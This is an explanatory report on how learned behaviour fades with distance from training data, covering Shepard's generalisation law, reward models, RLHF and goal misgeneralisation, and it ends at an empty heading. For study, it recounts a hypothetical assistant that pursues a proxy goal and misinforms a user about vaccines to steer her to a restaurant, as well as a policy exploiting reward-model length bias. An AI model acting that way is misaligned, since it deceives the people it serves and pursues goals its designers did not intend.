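# Similarity-Decay Generalisation and Goal Misgeneralisation in Reward Models and Policies

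## Reward models, policies and what it means to lose the intended goal

Machine-learning systems learn from a limited set of situations and then operate in others. Developers test a system before they release it, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that full coverage is becoming infeasible as systems move into open-ended settings. Even if a system behaved well in every situation they tried, developers still have to decide how far beyond those situations to trust it.

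Under a similarity-decay law, generalisation from a trained case to a new one falls smoothly and predictably as the distance between them grows. The idea comes from psychology, where Shepard's law describes how a learned response carries over to similar stimuli. If learned systems obeyed such a law, a developer could measure how far a new situation is from the trained cases and predict how much of the trained behaviour would remain.

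"Trained behaviour" covers several things. The influence of a single training example can fade, so that adding or removing it changes the output on similar inputs but hardly changes it on dissimilar ones. The system's skill can also fade, and the system can stop pursuing its intended goal, the one its designers wanted. These losses need not happen at the same distance from the training data, or in the same order.

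### Policies and reward models

A policy is the network that chooses actions or writes responses. Formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to make actions that earned a high reward more probable.

In a game, a line of code can supply the reward. Nobody knows how to write such a line for "a helpful answer", so developers train a second network to supply the number. This is a reward model: a network that learns from human or other judgements to score behaviour, usually from pairs of responses of which a judge preferred one. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives in full. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$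 and $r(x,y_2)$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. This is about 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by three points and about 3.05 for a pair ranked the wrong way round by the same margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

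The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score does not change the fit, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore cannot show which answer is better. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, not by its raw scores. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number can summarise them and that the annotator's identity does not matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. Even where they roughly hold, the score reflects whatever the annotators attended to in the responses they saw, and the training data do not directly constrain the score of a response unlike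 any of those.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, lays out how the reward model then trains the policy. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to get a starting policy. Contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and the reward model learned from those pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to raise

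$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting policy. (The full objective has an optional further term, which preserves performance on ordinary text.) Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the start.

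One reason to restrain optimisation is that it moves the policy's responses away from the reward model's training data. Most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT project involved responses from the starting policy, and optimisation makes other responses more common. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives this as the reason optimisation needs restraint. He describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as one stage of current post-training, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

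### When the situation changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. The new situations are called "off-distribution". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant books restaurants. Then the pandemic begins, and Alice would rather meet by video call.

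The intended goal, "arrange meetings where Alice prefers", and a proxy goal, "arrange meetings in restaurants", fit the assistant's training equally well. A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. The pandemic is a distinguishing environment, meaning a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. An assistant with the proxy goal would keep booking restaurants, and in the hypothetical dialogue it misinforms Alice about vaccines to get her to go to one.

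There was no pandemic during the training period, and nobody thought to vary this condition. Shah and colleagues point out that there are always many such fixed conditions, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, and distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short on the intended goal. Training in a non-distinguishing situation gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. Real training also stops a little short of the optimum, so it may accept a proxy-pursuing policy even when distinguishing situations are present, if they are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training situation in a thousand is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses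 at most 0.001 of average return, so a training process that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best can accept this one. The theorem establishes only that training can accept such a policy, and leaves open whether training will find it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the stricter case in which the intended and unintended goals have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may return one that optimises the unintended goal elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not help, because no number of such situations would separate the two goals.

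### Goal misgeneralisation and two things it is not

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal off-distribution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by two observable facts: the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, and it behaves more like an agent optimising some reward than like a mechanism with no goal. Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they count it as capable if a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fits a goal, not that the network stores one explicitly.

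If the policy behaves incompetently after the same shift, that is a capability failure, whatever its goal. For example, the scheduler might try to set up the video call but send Alice a dead link.

An incorrect reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes incorrect specifications from underspecified ones. If the assistant had earned a bonus for every restaurant bill, its reward would have been incorrect, and it would have been rewarded for booking restaurants against Alice's wishes even in training. In goal misgeneralisation, every reward the system received was correct, but the rewards did not single out one goal. The standard example is an agent trained on the game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic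 Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in one system.

Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from faulty feedback can require information that nobody recorded. For example, InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, which Shah and colleagues list only as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. If training contained few harmful requests, the model may have learned the proxy goal "give an informative answer", which produced bad answers to harmful requests. But the developers had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so the labellers may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

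Assuming the reward is correct, we still need to ask whether a policy keeps its skill in a new situation and whether it keeps the intended goal. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating these as two dimensions of robustness, but acknowledged that neither had an obvious measure yet.

| | Intended goal kept | Intended goal lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Skill kept** | Intended generalisation. The assistant asks whether Alice wants to meet in person or online, and arranges it. | Goal misgeneralisation. The assistant books a restaurant and talks Alice into going. |
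| **Skill lost** | Capability failure. The assistant tries to arrange a video call and sends a dead link. | Capability failure. The assistant sends a garbled restaurant booking that no restaurant can use. |

The bottom row is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. Observers infer a system's goal from what it brings about, so a system that brings about nothing coherent gives them little evidence. Clumsy attempts at the right goal may look identical to clumsy attempts at the wrong one.

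### What a usable law must supply

The definitions above leave open where goal misgeneralisation will happen. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions: a training environment diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They stress that these conditions are weak and that most realistic problems meet them. The goal the system learns then depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their account does not predict which goal training will yield. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this gap by studying whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour in unseen environments from how they trained it.

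A similarity-decay law is useful only if developers can compute the distance before they see how the system behaves. If they inferred the distance from the failures themselves, the law would be true by construction. The choice of distance also matters. In the hypothetical dialogues, Alice's opening request is word for word the same before and during the pandemic, so the distance measured on its text is zero, even though the date and the state of the world differ in ways that matter.

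The curve also has to fall steadily. If performance dropped, recovered and dropped again, success at one distance would give no assurance about cases closer to the training data. Testers rely on that assurance when they try a few hard cases and assume the easier ones are fine.

Finally, the law needs a length scale that carries over to new cases. In the simple form $e^{-d/\ell}$, $d$ is the distance and $\ell$ is the distance at which the curve has dropped to about 37%. If $\ell$ is 5 in one domain and 0.5 in another, a new case at distance 2 retains 67% in the first and 2% in the second. The law is supposed to save developers from testing in each new domain, and it loses that benefit if they have to test there to find $\ell$.

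### Why one curve cannot suffice

Even a law that met all these conditions could describe the wrong quantity. Let $S(d)$ be the probability that a system acts competently at distance $d$, and let $G(d)$ be the probability that its behaviour, when competent, serves the intended goal. An ordinary performance test measures $S(d)\,G(d)$, the share of cases with the outcome the designers wanted. The dangerous share is $S(d)\,(1-G(d))$, the cases in which the system acts competently but does not serve the intended goal.

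In two imaginary systems, skill and the goal both fade exponentially with distance. In system A, skill fades slowly, with a length scale of 10, and the goal fades quickly, with a length scale of 2. In system B, the two length scales are swapped. The product of the two curves is $e^{-0.6d}$ in both systems, so a performance test gives the same result for both at any distance. Their failures are quite different, as a calculation at distance 3.6 shows.

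| At distance 3.6 | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves as intended | 12% | 12% |
| Competent, wrong goal | 58% | 5% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A generalisation gradient is the measured curve of a learned response, or its accuracy, against distance. The same gradient can fit both systems perfectly without showing the difference that matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues explain that this difference matters because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

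In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the learned scores are systematically biased, better predictions can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

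There is also some reason to doubt that $G$ is a smooth function of distance. A proxy goal can produce perfect behaviour in a very distant situation if it still agrees with the intended goal there, and fail in a nearby one where the two goals differ. The direction of the change may therefore matter more than its size, and a law for skill could be accurate without determining how $G$ changes.

### Misranking and acting

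The two curves apply most directly to policies, which take actions. A reward model takes no actions and fails by misranking, which means giving the worse of two responses the higher score. The natural gradient to measure is how its accuracy on pairs of responses changes with distance from its training data.

Here too a single average can mislead. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and accuracy well below 50% means that the model is systematically following some other criterion. Length is a plausible one, and Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of the method. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer scores 80% on a test set where the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. That score averages 100% accuracy on those pairs and 0% on the rest, so it would change with the mix of pairs even if the model stayed the same.

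A reward model's misranking does no harm until something selects responses by their scores, as policy training does on a large scale. The error is a failure of generalisation in the reward model, whose training judgements may have been faultless, but for the policy it is an incorrect reward received during training. A policy that learns to write long, empty answers because the reward model scores them highly has therefore not misgeneralised.

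## The similarity-decay law and its tests in people and vision networks

In a classic generalisation experiment, a pigeon earns food by pecking at a key of one colour. The experimenter then changes the colour and counts how often the bird still pecks. The counts fall as the colour moves further from the original. Plotting them against the size of the change gives a generalisation gradient, which measures how far the effect of training on one colour extends to others.

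Physical distance between stimuli is a poor measure of their similarity. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, for example, yet violet looks more like red than green does. The Stanford psychologist Roger Shepard instead measured the distance between internal representations of the stimuli. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he reported that the probability of generalising from one stimulus to another falls approximately exponentially with distance in this "psychological space".

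### Recovering a psychological space from behaviour

Nobody can observe a pigeon's psychological space directly, so Shepard inferred it from responses. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a subject gives the response it learned for stimulus $i$ when it meets stimulus $j$. Shepard's measure of generalisation between the two is

$$g_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}$$

The formula takes the geometric mean of the error rates in the two directions and corrects for subjects who do not always give the learned response to a stimulus. If a subject responds correctly to each stimulus 80% of the time, gives the first response to the second stimulus 10% of the time and gives the second response to the first stimulus 40% of the time, then $g$ is $0.2/0.8$, or 0.25. The 0.2 is the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.4.

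Multidimensional scaling turns a table of these values into a map. The algorithm gives each stimulus a starting position, compares the distances on the map with the table, and moves the points until more similar pairs lie closer together. Shepard's version, non-metric scaling, tries to match only the order of the similarities. It assumes nothing about how fast similarity falls with distance, so the shape of the curve comes from the data. The points also have little freedom if the map has few dimensions. For example, 120 images form 7,140 pairs, but a four-dimensional map has only 480 coordinates to fit them.

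The downward direction of the curve is less informative, because the algorithm arranges the points to produce it. The map also can't be built without the subjects' responses, so it doesn't meet the requirement that developers be able to compute a distance before they see how a system behaves.

Shepard found his curve for stimuli including geometric shapes, phonemes, colours and Morse code signals, according to *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023). The colour data came from pigeons as well as people. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, the bees' responses followed the law for both the distance and direction of a landmark.

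### Deriving the exponential

Shepard also gave a reason to expect this curve. Suppose a bird eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it edible. Other berries of that kind differ a little, so the edible ones occupy a region of psychological space. The bird knows one point in the region but not the region's size or position. Shepard assumed that a natural kind forms one connected region, and *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 2001) presents this as a general fact about the environments in which animals evolve.

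Suppose a second berry lies at distance $d$ from the first. If berries differ only in colour, the region is an interval, whose length we call $s$. The interval must cover the first berry, and the bird has no reason to prefer one such position over another. The positions that cover the first berry span a length $s$, and those that cover both berries span a length $s-d$. The probability that the second berry is edible is therefore $1-d/s$ if $d$ is less than $s$, and zero otherwise. With $s=10$ and $d=4$, it is 60%.

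The bird does not know $s$, so it has to average over the possible lengths. Suppose it considers lengths of 5, 10 and 20 equally likely.

| Distance | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 13% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 7% |

For each length, the probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, but the average of the three probabilities falls along a curve. It drops quickly at first, while all three are falling, and then more slowly as those for the shorter lengths reach zero. With only three lengths, the average already comes close to halving every four units.

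For a continuous range of lengths, the average becomes an integral:

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

Here $p(s)$ is the bird's belief about the length after it has eaten the first berry. Differentiating twice gives $g''(d) = p(d)/d$, which is never negative, so the curve never gets steeper with distance, whatever the bird believes about lengths. Mathematicians call this shape convex, but papers on Shepard's law call it "concave" or "concave upward", meaning steep at first and then flattening.

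An exact exponential requires a particular belief. In 1990, Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explained that any reasonable belief gives roughly an exponential, and that the maximum-entropy belief gives exactly one. The maximum-entropy belief is the one that assumes least beyond an average length, and its density is $\lambda e^{-\lambda s}$. A long interval is more likely than a short one to cover the first berry, in proportion to its length. Once the bird has eaten that berry, its belief is therefore $p(s)=\lambda^2 s\,e^{-\lambda s}$, and the integral becomes

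$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \lambda^2 (s-d)\,e^{-\lambda s}\,ds$$

Substituting $u=s-d$ takes a factor $e^{-\lambda d}$ outside:

$$g(d) = e^{-\lambda d}\int_0^\infty \lambda^2 u\,e^{-\lambda u}\,du = e^{-\lambda d}$$

The remaining integral equals 1 because it adds up a complete probability distribution. With $\lambda=0.1$, the bird gives a berry at distance 4 a 67% chance of being edible, falling to 37% at distance 10, 14% at distance 20 and 5% at distance 30.

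In the form $e^{-d/\ell}$, the length scale $\ell$ is $1/\lambda$, or 10 here. The average region length under $p(s)$ is $2/\lambda$, so the length scale is half the region length the bird expects on average. A learner that expects wide regions in one domain and narrow ones in another will have a different length scale in each. Shepard's argument explains why the exponential shape might be universal, but it doesn't give developers a length scale they could use across domains.

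### Two ways of adding up differences

Stimuli usually differ in more than one respect, and Shepard found that two metrics were enough to describe his data. The city-block metric adds the differences along each dimension, while the Euclidean metric is the straight-line distance. If two stimuli differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another, the city-block distance is 7 and the Euclidean distance is 5. With a length scale of 5, generalisation is 25% under the city-block metric and 37% under the Euclidean metric.

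City-block distance suits dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as the size and tilt of a shape. Euclidean distance suits dimensions that fuse in perception, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour. The derivation accounts for the difference. If a region's extent along one dimension is independent of its extent along the other, the two probabilities multiply:

$$e^{-\lambda d_1}\times e^{-\lambda d_2} = e^{-\lambda(d_1+d_2)}$$

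The exponent contains the city-block distance. If the extents tend to be large or small together, the contours of equal generalisation become rounder and the Euclidean metric fits better.

### Learning from many examples

The derivation covers a learner with a single example, whereas a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons. Bayesian versions of the theory extend it to multiple examples by keeping the average over possible regions and changing how the evidence weights them. If the examples are drawn at random from the true region, each has probability $1/s$ under a region of size $s$, so the weight after $n$ examples is $1/s^n$. Smaller regions that contain all the examples therefore gain weight over larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is called the size principle. A region of length 10 outweighs one of length 20 by a factor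 of 2 after one example, 8 after three and 1,024 after ten.

A short calculation shows the effect on generalisation. Suppose the examples span a range $r$ and the learner starts with no preference for any scale of region, which means a prior proportional to $1/s$. The probability that the region extends a further distance $d$ on one side is then

$$\left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the examples span 10 units and a new case lies 5 units beyond them, the probability of generalising to it is 67% after two examples, 30% after four and 3% after ten. If the four examples had spanned 20 units, it would have been 51%. An ideal learner should therefore generalise less outside a narrow range as it sees more examples from within it, and more when the examples are more varied. Adding up one exponential curve per training example predicts the opposite effect of more examples, since each one can only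 raise the total.

Whether the size principle applies depends on how the examples were generated. A policy that learns from answers written by contractors sees samples of good behaviour, so the principle applies fairly naturally. A reward model sees pairs of responses from another source, which a judge then labels. In that case, all that matters is whether a region fits the labels, and small regions get no extra weight. A network trained by gradient descent may not behave like an ideal Bayesian learner in either case.

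The Bayesian version does not require a space. A person who is told that 64 belongs to a set defined by an arithmetical rule may well think 32 is more likely to belong than 65. The candidate regions are then sets such as "powers of two" and "even numbers", so the gradient along the number line is jagged. A smooth gradient requires candidate regions based on distance along the axis.

### Other explanations and what they imply for networks

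Shepard's explanation relies on natural kinds and on evolution, which shaped the space in which animals represent them, whereas an artificial network gets its space from training. Shepard and Kannappan compared the mapping from stimuli to psychological space with the mapping from a network's inputs to its hidden units.

They also built a small network that implemented the theory. It had 20 input units for 20 stimuli along a line, such as tones of rising pitch, and layers of hidden units that responded to increasingly wide ranges of inputs. After training on stimulus 10, the response fell exponentially on either side. More training raised the whole curve without changing its shape. A second rewarded stimulus produced a second peak, and an unrewarded neighbour produced a sharp drop. When they let the input connections change too, and trained ten responses in turn with the same boundary between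 rewarded and unrewarded stimuli, a new response generalised less across that boundary. Training had increased the distance between stimuli on opposite sides of the boundary, so distances measured before training would no longer have been accurate.

Shepard and Kannappan made their network's connection weights decay exponentially from layer to layer, so the exponential gradient was expected. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes another network with an approximately exponential gradient, which likewise follows from assumptions about how the network represents stimuli. Both models show that a network can implement the law, but they are weak evidence that a network will arrive at it by itself.

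A rival explanation, which Marjieh and colleagues credit to Sims, starts from efficient coding. A perceptual system with limited capacity inevitably confuses some stimuli. To minimise its average loss within that capacity, it should make the probability of a confusion fall exponentially with the loss that confusion causes. The distance between two stimuli is then the loss from confusing them. For an artificial learner, the training objective would determine this loss, so two situations could be far apart to a designer but close together for the network if confusing them never raised the training loss. The same applies to an intended goal and a proxy goal that earn the same reward throughout training.

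Frank derives the exponential from measurement invariance, without assuming a learner. If the scale's zero point is arbitrary, adding a constant to every distance should change the pattern only by an overall factor. Only an exponential has that property, because each step of the same length multiplies the response by the same number. On this account, an exponential gradient in a network would be little evidence of how the network learns, and the length scale would still have to be measured.

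*Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) suggested that systematically varying networks' architecture and training could help decide between such accounts. Its own experiment tested existing networks, using a method borrowed from a study of people.

### Natural images and human judgements

Most earlier tests used small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, with 120 images each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They reanalysed 214,200 existing judgements of how similar two images were, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then collected 390,819 new judgements about generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States, who were asked how likely the animal in one image was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious so that participants could not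 rely on technical knowledge.

The researchers built a four-dimensional map for each set of images and each type of judgement, then fitted several curves to the judgements as a function of distance. An exponential curve fitted the judgements better than a straight line in every case.

| Variance explained | Similarity: exponential | Similarity: straight line | Shared enzyme: exponential | Shared enzyme: straight line |
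| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 85.4% | 78.4% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Fruits | 57.5% | 44.1% | 32.0% | 30.1% |
| Vegetables | 64.5% | 50.9% | 20.2% | 18.4% |

A much more flexible curve, built from 20 pieces, fit hardly better than the exponential. But a quadratic with the same number of parameters as the exponential fit almost as well, and it always bent the same way. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the curve flattens with distance than that it is exponential.

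The support is also weaker for the enzyme question, the one that asks people to generalise. The exponential explained only about two percentage points more of the variance than the straight line, partly because the ratings were noisy. When the researchers randomly split the vegetable ratings in half, the halves correlated at only 0.19, so no curve could have fitted them closely. The fitted exponential for vegetables also levelled off at about 0.38, on a scale where an image compared with itself scores 1, whereas the simple form $e^{-d/\ell}$ falls to zero. A floor above zero is reasonable because any two vegetables have something in common.

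Judgements of similarity and generalisation were not interchangeable either, with correlations between the two of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables.

### Distances inside vision networks

Carstensen and colleagues replaced the map with the networks' own representations. A network represents an image as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space. The researchers used 24 pretrained vision models from eight families. Some were trained to classify images, some to match images with text, and some to find structure in images without labels. For each of six sets of 120 images, the researchers computed the distance between every pair of embeddings in each model's final hidden layer. They used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings, and got similar results with Euclidean distance.

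They then plotted human similarity ratings for the same pairs against these distances. Very similar pairs were rare, so they divided the distances into 100 equal bins and averaged within each to keep the many dissimilar pairs from dominating the fit. They fitted each curve to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Curve | Variance explained | Typical error, on a 0–1 scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
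| Straight line | 68% | 0.102 |
| Exponential | 82% | 0.075 |
| Quadratic | 84% | 0.072 |
| Gaussian | 85% | 0.064 |

The curves fit better than the straight line in all eight families. More than 83% of the quadratic fits were steep at first and then flattened. These figures come from the binned averages, and the fits to individual pairs were looser.

The networks' distances also explained about 87% of the variance in the distances on the map that the researchers derived from human judgements. A baseline that compared the images pixel by pixel explained 8%, and no curved fit to the pixel distances was reliably better than a straight line across the image sets, so the agreement depends on something the networks learned. *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025), a companion abstract with 26 models, examined one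 network layer by layer and found a strong, reliable advantage for the curved fits only in that network's last four hidden layers. Models that had learned to match images with text were consistently among the closest to the human data.

Two details complicate a simple reading of the title. The best-fitting curve, the Gaussian, starts flat, then steepens and levels off, so near zero distance it differs from the curve Shepard derived for generalisation from a single example. Shepard expected noise to turn the exponential into a Gaussian in more complicated learning, so the researchers accept both as forms of the law. But in the companion abstract, the exponential best fit the map derived from people, so the curve differs somewhat between the networks' spaces and the human one.

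The other problem is that people rated very similar images as more alike than the fitted curve predicted, for every model and every image set. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, might lie too far apart in the network's space. A developer who used these distances to flag unfamiliar inputs could wrongly flag images that people consider very similar to the training data. Training on human similarity judgements would not obviously fix this, since DreamSim, the only model family trained that way, did no better than the others.

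The vertical axis shows human judgements, so the experiment measured whether people find two images similar when a network represents them as close together. A more basic limit is that it did not measure how far a network extends what it has learned, because researchers did not train any network to give a new response to one image and then test it on the others. Even in people, similarity is an imperfect guide to generalisation, as the enzyme question showed. To test the law in a network, researchers would have to fix the distances in advance, train the network on some cases, and record its responses to others.

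### Gradients from the networks themselves

*Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) came closer to such a test by measuring a network's own responses. The researchers trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to sort photographs into 15 groups of animals, such as bears, frogs and owls. Of the 3,019 images, 1,825 showed camouflaged animals. The network's last layer has one unit for each group, and the unit's activation indicates how strongly the network assigns an image to that group. The researchers used the 15 activations to place each image in a three-dimensional space. For each group, they then plotted its unit's activation against distance from the group's centre.

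When the researchers used the average position of the group as its centre, the points split into two branches, one falling with distance and one rising, so the same distance went with two quite different responses. They then tried points on a grid until they found a centre from which the activation fell steadily. From this "true center" the gradients were noisy but close to straight lines, with none of the flattening that Shepard's law predicts.

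The geometry of the plot could explain both results, because the activation on the vertical axis is also one of the quantities that define the space in which the researchers measured distance. Suppose a group's images lie along a line at positions equal to their activations, from 0 to 10. Images at distance 3 from the middle have activations of 2 and 8, so the plot has two branches. If distance is measured from the top end instead, activation is 10 minus the distance, and the plot is one straight line. The steady fall is also partly a result of the search, since the researchers chose the centre that produced it. Carstensen and colleagues call the earlier evidence from artificial systems scarce and inconclusive, and cite this study as an example.

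Its most useful result for distribution shift concerns a network trained only on clear photographs, which was 83% accurate on new clear images and 52% accurate on camouflaged ones. The camouflaged animals lay on the same falling line as the clear ones, mostly towards its lower end, even though the researchers had located the centre from clear images alone. Distance from the centre therefore carried some information about a kind of image absent from training. To compute that distance, however, the researchers had to run each image through the network and read the same activations that determine the network's answer.

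## What a trained network outputs as inputs move away from its data

In kernel regression, a simple learning method, responses fade with distance from the training data. Kernel regression also describes neural networks under some conditions, so it could help explain why a network's responses should fade, which comparing distances inside a vision network with human judgements doesn't do.

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression compares a new input with every training example and adds up the results:

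$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ come from the training labels. If the training examples are far apart, each weight almost equals its example's label, so the prediction is a sum of labels weighted by similarity. If the examples are close together, the method adjusts the weights so that near-duplicates do not count twice.

With the kernel $e^{-d/\ell}$, $\ell=2$ and a single training point labelled 1, kernel regression outputs 1 at that point, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 6. If a second point, also labelled 1, is added two units to the right of the first, the output two units further right is 0.37, the same as the second point would give alone. Adding the two curves at full weight would give 0.50 there, but kernel regression reduces both weights to 0.73. With this kernel on a line, only the outermost training point affects predictions beyond the edge of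 the data, so extra examples inside the range do not change those predictions.

The output is only 0.05 at distance 6 because the training point's influence has faded there. It is no evidence about the true label, and if that label is 1, the prediction is badly wrong. Changing the training point's label from 0 to 1 would move the output by 1 at the point itself but by only 0.05 at distance 6.

### The kernel of a neural network

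A neural network doesn't keep its training examples, but each training step has a similar structure. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the squared error on an example $x$ with label $y$. The step changes the network's parameters $\theta$, which also changes the output at another input $x'$, by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,\Theta(x,x'),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

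Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction. If $\Theta(x,x)$ is 10 and $\Theta(x,x')$ is 4, a step that raises the output at $x$ by 0.10 raises the output at $x'$ by 0.04.

In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced the kernel, proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. This makes it possible to solve for the course of training, as *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains. If such a network is trained to convergence with squared error, its prediction, averaged over random starting parameters, is the kernel regression prediction with $\Theta$ as the kernel.

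In fully connected ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, this kernel falls off much as Shepard's curve does. Geifman and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that when all inputs have the same length, the kernel closely resembles $e^{-cd}$ after rescaling and a constant shift. They proved that the two kernels can represent the same functions for two-layer networks, and *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) extended the result to deeper ones. On 90 small datasets, the neural tangent kernel averaged 81.95% accuracy and a version of the exponential kernel 81.74%.

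This gives a reason to expect a decay law in networks without appealing to natural kinds or evolution. The length scale also depends on depth, since Geifman and colleagues found that deeper networks have more sharply peaked kernels. In this idealised setting, a developer could compute the length scale from the architecture before training.

One of the two conditions on this result is that inputs lie on a sphere. Without that condition, in a network with no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its output), multiplying an input by ten also multiplies its kernel value with every training example by ten, so training has more influence on the output as the input moves away from the data in that direction.

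The other is the constant kernel, which the architecture determines before training. Real networks learn their own features, so training changes which inputs count as similar, as it did in Shepard and Kannappan's small network. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey with the same title as the original paper, the kernel is constant only when the parameters are scaled in a particular way, which differs from the usual one.

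Fixed kernels can be much less accurate than deep networks. On HIGGS, a set of 11 million simulated particle collisions, Geifman and colleagues report a score of 82.1 for the neural tangent kernel and quote an earlier result of 88.5 for a deep network. The score is the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A shallow network scored 81.6, so much of the deep network's advantage probably comes from what it learned about the inputs.

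Similarity-weighted prediction can still describe trained networks if the similarity measure suits the architecture. Convolutional networks process an image in small patches. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula that restores damaged images from patches of the training images, and compares its outputs with those of trained networks. For a network trained on small pictures of faces, the formula also predicted outputs on unfamiliar kinds of images, most accurately when the noise was strong. An image made of familiar patches can still differ as a whole from every training image, so distance between whole images would be the wrong measure here.

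### Outputs that grow without limit

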